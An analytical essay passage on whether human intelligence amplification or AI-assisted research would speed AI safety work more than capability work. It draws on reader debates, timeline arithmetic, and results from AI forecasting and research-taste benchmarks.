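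His broadest worry is that people would become more capable without becoming wiser. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength without an adult's self-control would be a disaster. The concern is realistic because IQ is fairly easy to measure, which makes it the natural target for amplification, and psychologists have found that rationality is partly separate from it. Benson-Tilsen replies in his first essay that judgement and wisdom are also difficult mental tasks, so greater brainpower should help with them.

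### Millions of very intelligent people

One reader of the sequel thought this reply could already be checked against people with very high IQs. The reader estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145, and said that almost none of them work on AI risk, though all have had the chance to think about AI by now. The mathematician Terence Tao was one example of someone who doesn't. The reader concluded that "strategic competence" has surprisingly little to do with intelligence, so amplification might create new problems faster than it helped people choose the right problems to work on.

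Another reader objected that the estimate was too high because it applied an average from the richest and healthiest countries to the whole world. Recalculations in the same discussion ranged from 1 million to 7.5 million, with most of these people in East Asia. Someone replying to the main objection accepted that how strategically competent people would be after amplification might be the most important open question. They guessed that amplification would still be very valuable, but that people would also need to improve other traits and the culture in which enhanced children grew up.

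The objection is weaker than it seems, because hardly anyone of any intelligence works on AI risk. Suppose that 3,000 people do, that 1,000 of them have IQs above 145, and that six million people in the world have IQs that high. Then one in 6,000 of the very intelligent works on AI risk, compared with about one in four million of everyone else. Intelligence would strongly predict working on the problem, even though almost all very intelligent people did something else. But the comparison with capability work matters more. If ten of the newly amplified people joined capability work for every one who joined safety work, the reader's worry would be justified even if all of them were excellent strategists.

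### Relative speed

The dispute is mostly about which kind of work would speed up more. Suppose ordinary researchers need 30 years to learn how to make superintelligence safe and 15 years to build it. If amplification doubles the speed of both, safety work takes 15 years and capability work takes 7.5, so the dangerous system still comes first. If it triples the speed of safety work but makes capability work only a quarter faster, they take 10 and 12 years, so researchers know how to make the system safe before anyone can build it. With these starting figures, amplification reverses the order only if it multiplies the speed of safety work by more than twice as large a factor as it does capability work.

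Now suppose that a law could keep people from building the dangerous system, but that passing it would take 13 years however clever anyone was. Without amplification, the law would arrive two years before the system. If amplification doubled the speed of all research, the system would arrive five and a half years before the law. In this case, speeding up both kinds of research equally removes a protection that would have worked. If amplification instead tripled the speed of safety work and made capability work a quarter faster, the law would still arrive a year after the system, but researchers would have solved the safety problem by then.

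No one has measured how much faster either kind of research would go with amplification. Benson-Tilsen's first essay gives reasons to expect something like the tripling, and his second gives reasons to expect equal gains or worse.

### Waiting for the children to grow up

These calculations also assume that amplified researchers could start today. Benson-Tilsen puts most of his hope in reprogenetics, technology that lets parents make genetic choices for their future children. A reader commenting on *New cause area*, his March 2026 appeal for more work on this, pointed out that a child born today with enhanced abilities would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years.

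The technology isn't ready either. A commenter on his earlier essay suggested that with $200 million to $1 billion, researchers might develop a strong form of it within five to ten years. If so, the first enhanced researchers would start work between about 2051 and 2061. Another reader guessed that safe trials over two generations would take around 50 years. Either timeline would probably be too late to help if human-level AI arrived in 2042 or 2050, the forecasts from the latest survey of AI researchers and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

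Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody should be more than 80% confident that such AI will come within 15 years. Even on fairly short timelines, he thinks that having a long-term solution in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the risk by about a percentage point. If dangerous AI had a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it would arrive between years 40 and 50 would be about 1%. At 5% a year, it would be about 5%. These figures assume that amplification, once available, would remove the danger completely. They also depend on the chance that dangerous AI will take more than 40 years to arrive. Someone who puts that chance at only 0.5% can't expect a gain of more than half a percentage point. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came eight months after his appeal, is a reason to think the chance is lower.

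His other reply is that a pause would provide the missing time, and that people would then need something to do with it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree. They write that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that the race to superintelligence has to stop first.

The harder the safety problem is, the more useful amplification would be during a pause. If safety work needs 30 years and capability work needs 15, a 15-year pause in capability work is enough, and the enhanced children would still be at school when it ended. If safety work needs 100 years, the pause would have to last 85 years without amplification. If enhanced researchers arrived after 25 years and tripled the speed of the remaining safety work, they would finish it in year 50. Capability work would take 12 years at the faster speed, so the pause would need to last only 38 years. Amplification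 therefore makes most sense to people who, like Yudkowsky and Soares, think the problem is far beyond today's researchers and a pause of several decades is possible.

Some readers rejected the idea entirely for other reasons. One argued that repeated discussion of eugenics drives people away from the effective altruism movement and damages its work in poorer countries. Another pointed out that inventors don't control how societies use a technology, and expected Bulgarians to treat Romanians as inferior if Bulgaria adopted genetic enhancement and Romania banned it. Benson-Tilsen says that he opposes eugenic policies and wants the technology to be cheap and open to all parents. He also expects enhanced children to vary too much to form a distinct class. These objections also bear on safety, because his own list of dangers includes the possibility that conflict over enhancement will distract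 governments from AI.

A third reader said a charity that reduces children's exposure to lead could raise IQs for less than $1 a point. Benson-Tilsen welcomed this but answered that humanity also needs more people of exceptional ability, and that the benefit of removing lead can be gained only once. His answer follows from the view that safety work depends on a few extraordinary minds. If it depends more on carrying out known ideas well, as another reader thought, raising average ability might help more.

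### AI forecasters catch up with the best people

AI can add to human ability without a 25-year wait. Forecasting is a good place to measure progress, because superforecasters provide a human standard. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on questions about data series, such as share prices, and on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI scored better than the median superforecaster on the market questions, which no AI had done before.

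The institute's expert panel had expected this to take longer. In its fifth survey wave, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The July result is closer to a draw than a win, so none of these forecasts has failed yet. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many of those who gave early dates thought the milestone wouldn't mean much. One said that if the institute tests enough systems, one will eventually pass by luck.

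Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but some of its criticisms are strong. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Teamwork and frequent updating were among the habits associated with accuracy in the intelligence tournaments. The AI systems have since answered different questions, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but it admits that this method becomes less reliable over time.

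Another problem is that the AI systems can see the current price on market questions and may copy it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none clearly beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat it either. On these questions, a forecaster could apparently match the best humans by repeating the market price.

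Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. It keeps the professionals' answers hidden. The table shows the AI team's average score against the professionals. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's score |
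|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two gaps are small enough to be due to chance. In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system (Metaculus). By summer only four did (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close, though he has been working with an AI forecasting company.

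By late 2026 AI forecasters were about level with the best people on ordinary short-range questions. Decisions about AI safety also need conditional forecasts, such as how a one-year delay in training would change the chance of a disaster. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts its author consulted expected gradual improvement. AI forecasters have no more scored examples about extinction to learn from than people do.

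### AI that chooses experiments

AI may affect the race between safety and capability work more directly by doing research. In late 2025, the fourth wave of the expert panel's survey asked how AI would change AI companies. The median expert expected the top AI companies' value per employee to rise by about 40% by 2030, from $14.2 million to $20 million. Experts also gave an even chance that at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2032. They seem to have expected AI to multiply what a small team could do, but gradually. Individual forecasts also varied a good deal. AI reached the median expert's 2030 forecast for hard programming problems soon after the survey, but a quarter of superforecasters had expected it to solve at least 60% of them by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

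Besides writing code, researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced chip. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding AI under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard.

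Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, though the true figure could be from about 1.2 to 4.4. A ratio of 2.3 is roughly like taking 17 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

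Recent models reach a good result much faster than earlier ones, but the quality of the final results has not improved any faster than before. Relative to the experts, it has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023. The models also have some weaknesses as experimenters. The best human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

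Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI search the literature for the ideas behind 540 of the models' submissions, and it found none with a wholly new component. The human experts' submissions had none either. About 72% of them combined known methods in new ways, 20% followed standard recipes and 8% modified a known method. So a lack of invention doesn't distinguish the models from people who have 40 hours of computing time. It might matter more over several years, since human researchers do sometimes invent things in that time.

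If the trend since December carried over to research at the leading laboratories, it would leave even less time for slow ways of raising human ability. In what they call a naive extrapolation, Jaffe and Sherburn put their figures into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The problems in their test need only one chip and can be scored quickly and clearly, and the test leaves out the choice of which problem to work on.

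### Does safety work gain as much?

AI systems can help with both kinds of research, but their performance may depend heavily on having a clear score. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to devise their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54, though four problems are too few to rule out chance. The experts could see the score, and they might also have done worse without it.

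Much safety research has no clear score. For example, a team that wants to know whether a model is lying must first decide what the model believes. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI can judge proposals for this kind of work. They had experienced safety researchers rate AI-written proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their ratings. They then used the ratings that the researchers felt strongly about to choose 92 pairs of proposals in which one was clearly preferred. Other researchers agreed with these preferences about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

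Claude Opus 5 did about as well as the best human experts on Jaffe and Sherburn's four problems when it could see the score, but little better than chance at judging safety proposals. This hints that AI currently helps more with work that has a clear measure of success. It doesn't show that safety work as such gains less. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators distinguishes whether work is on safety or capabilities from whether its results are easy to check. Some safety work is easy to check, and one of Jaffe and Sherburn's problems was about making models resist hostile prompts. The two tests are also scored differently. Jaffe and Sherburn's problems are scored on real results, while the proposal judgements are scored on agreement with researchers, who may be wrong and who agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals.

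Suppose, as another invented example, that AI makes easily checked work five times as fast and doesn't affect the rest. If 12 of the 15 years of capability work are easy to check, that work will take 5.4 years. If 15 of the 30 years of safety work are easy to check, that work will take 18 years. Capability work becomes almost three times as fast and safety work less than twice as fast. Safety work would speed up more than capability work if it had the larger share of easily checked work.

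Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI can do the hardest part of safety work in time. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers cannot solve would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and that people would have no reliable way to check its answer. Baig and colleagues, who are less pessimistic, think automated safety research may become necessary if automated capability research outpaces efforts to reduce the risks. They expect that future models could close the gap with human judges.

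A laboratory can also decide who gets the extra ability. If it gives safety researchers 5% of its computing power and AI makes every experiment twice as informative, they still get only 5% of the benefit. They could get a larger share of the benefit if they received more of the computing power or could use new models first. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new model for capability research, which could give its safety researchers a head start. If a new model arrived every three months, they would have the newest model to themselves about 15% of the time.
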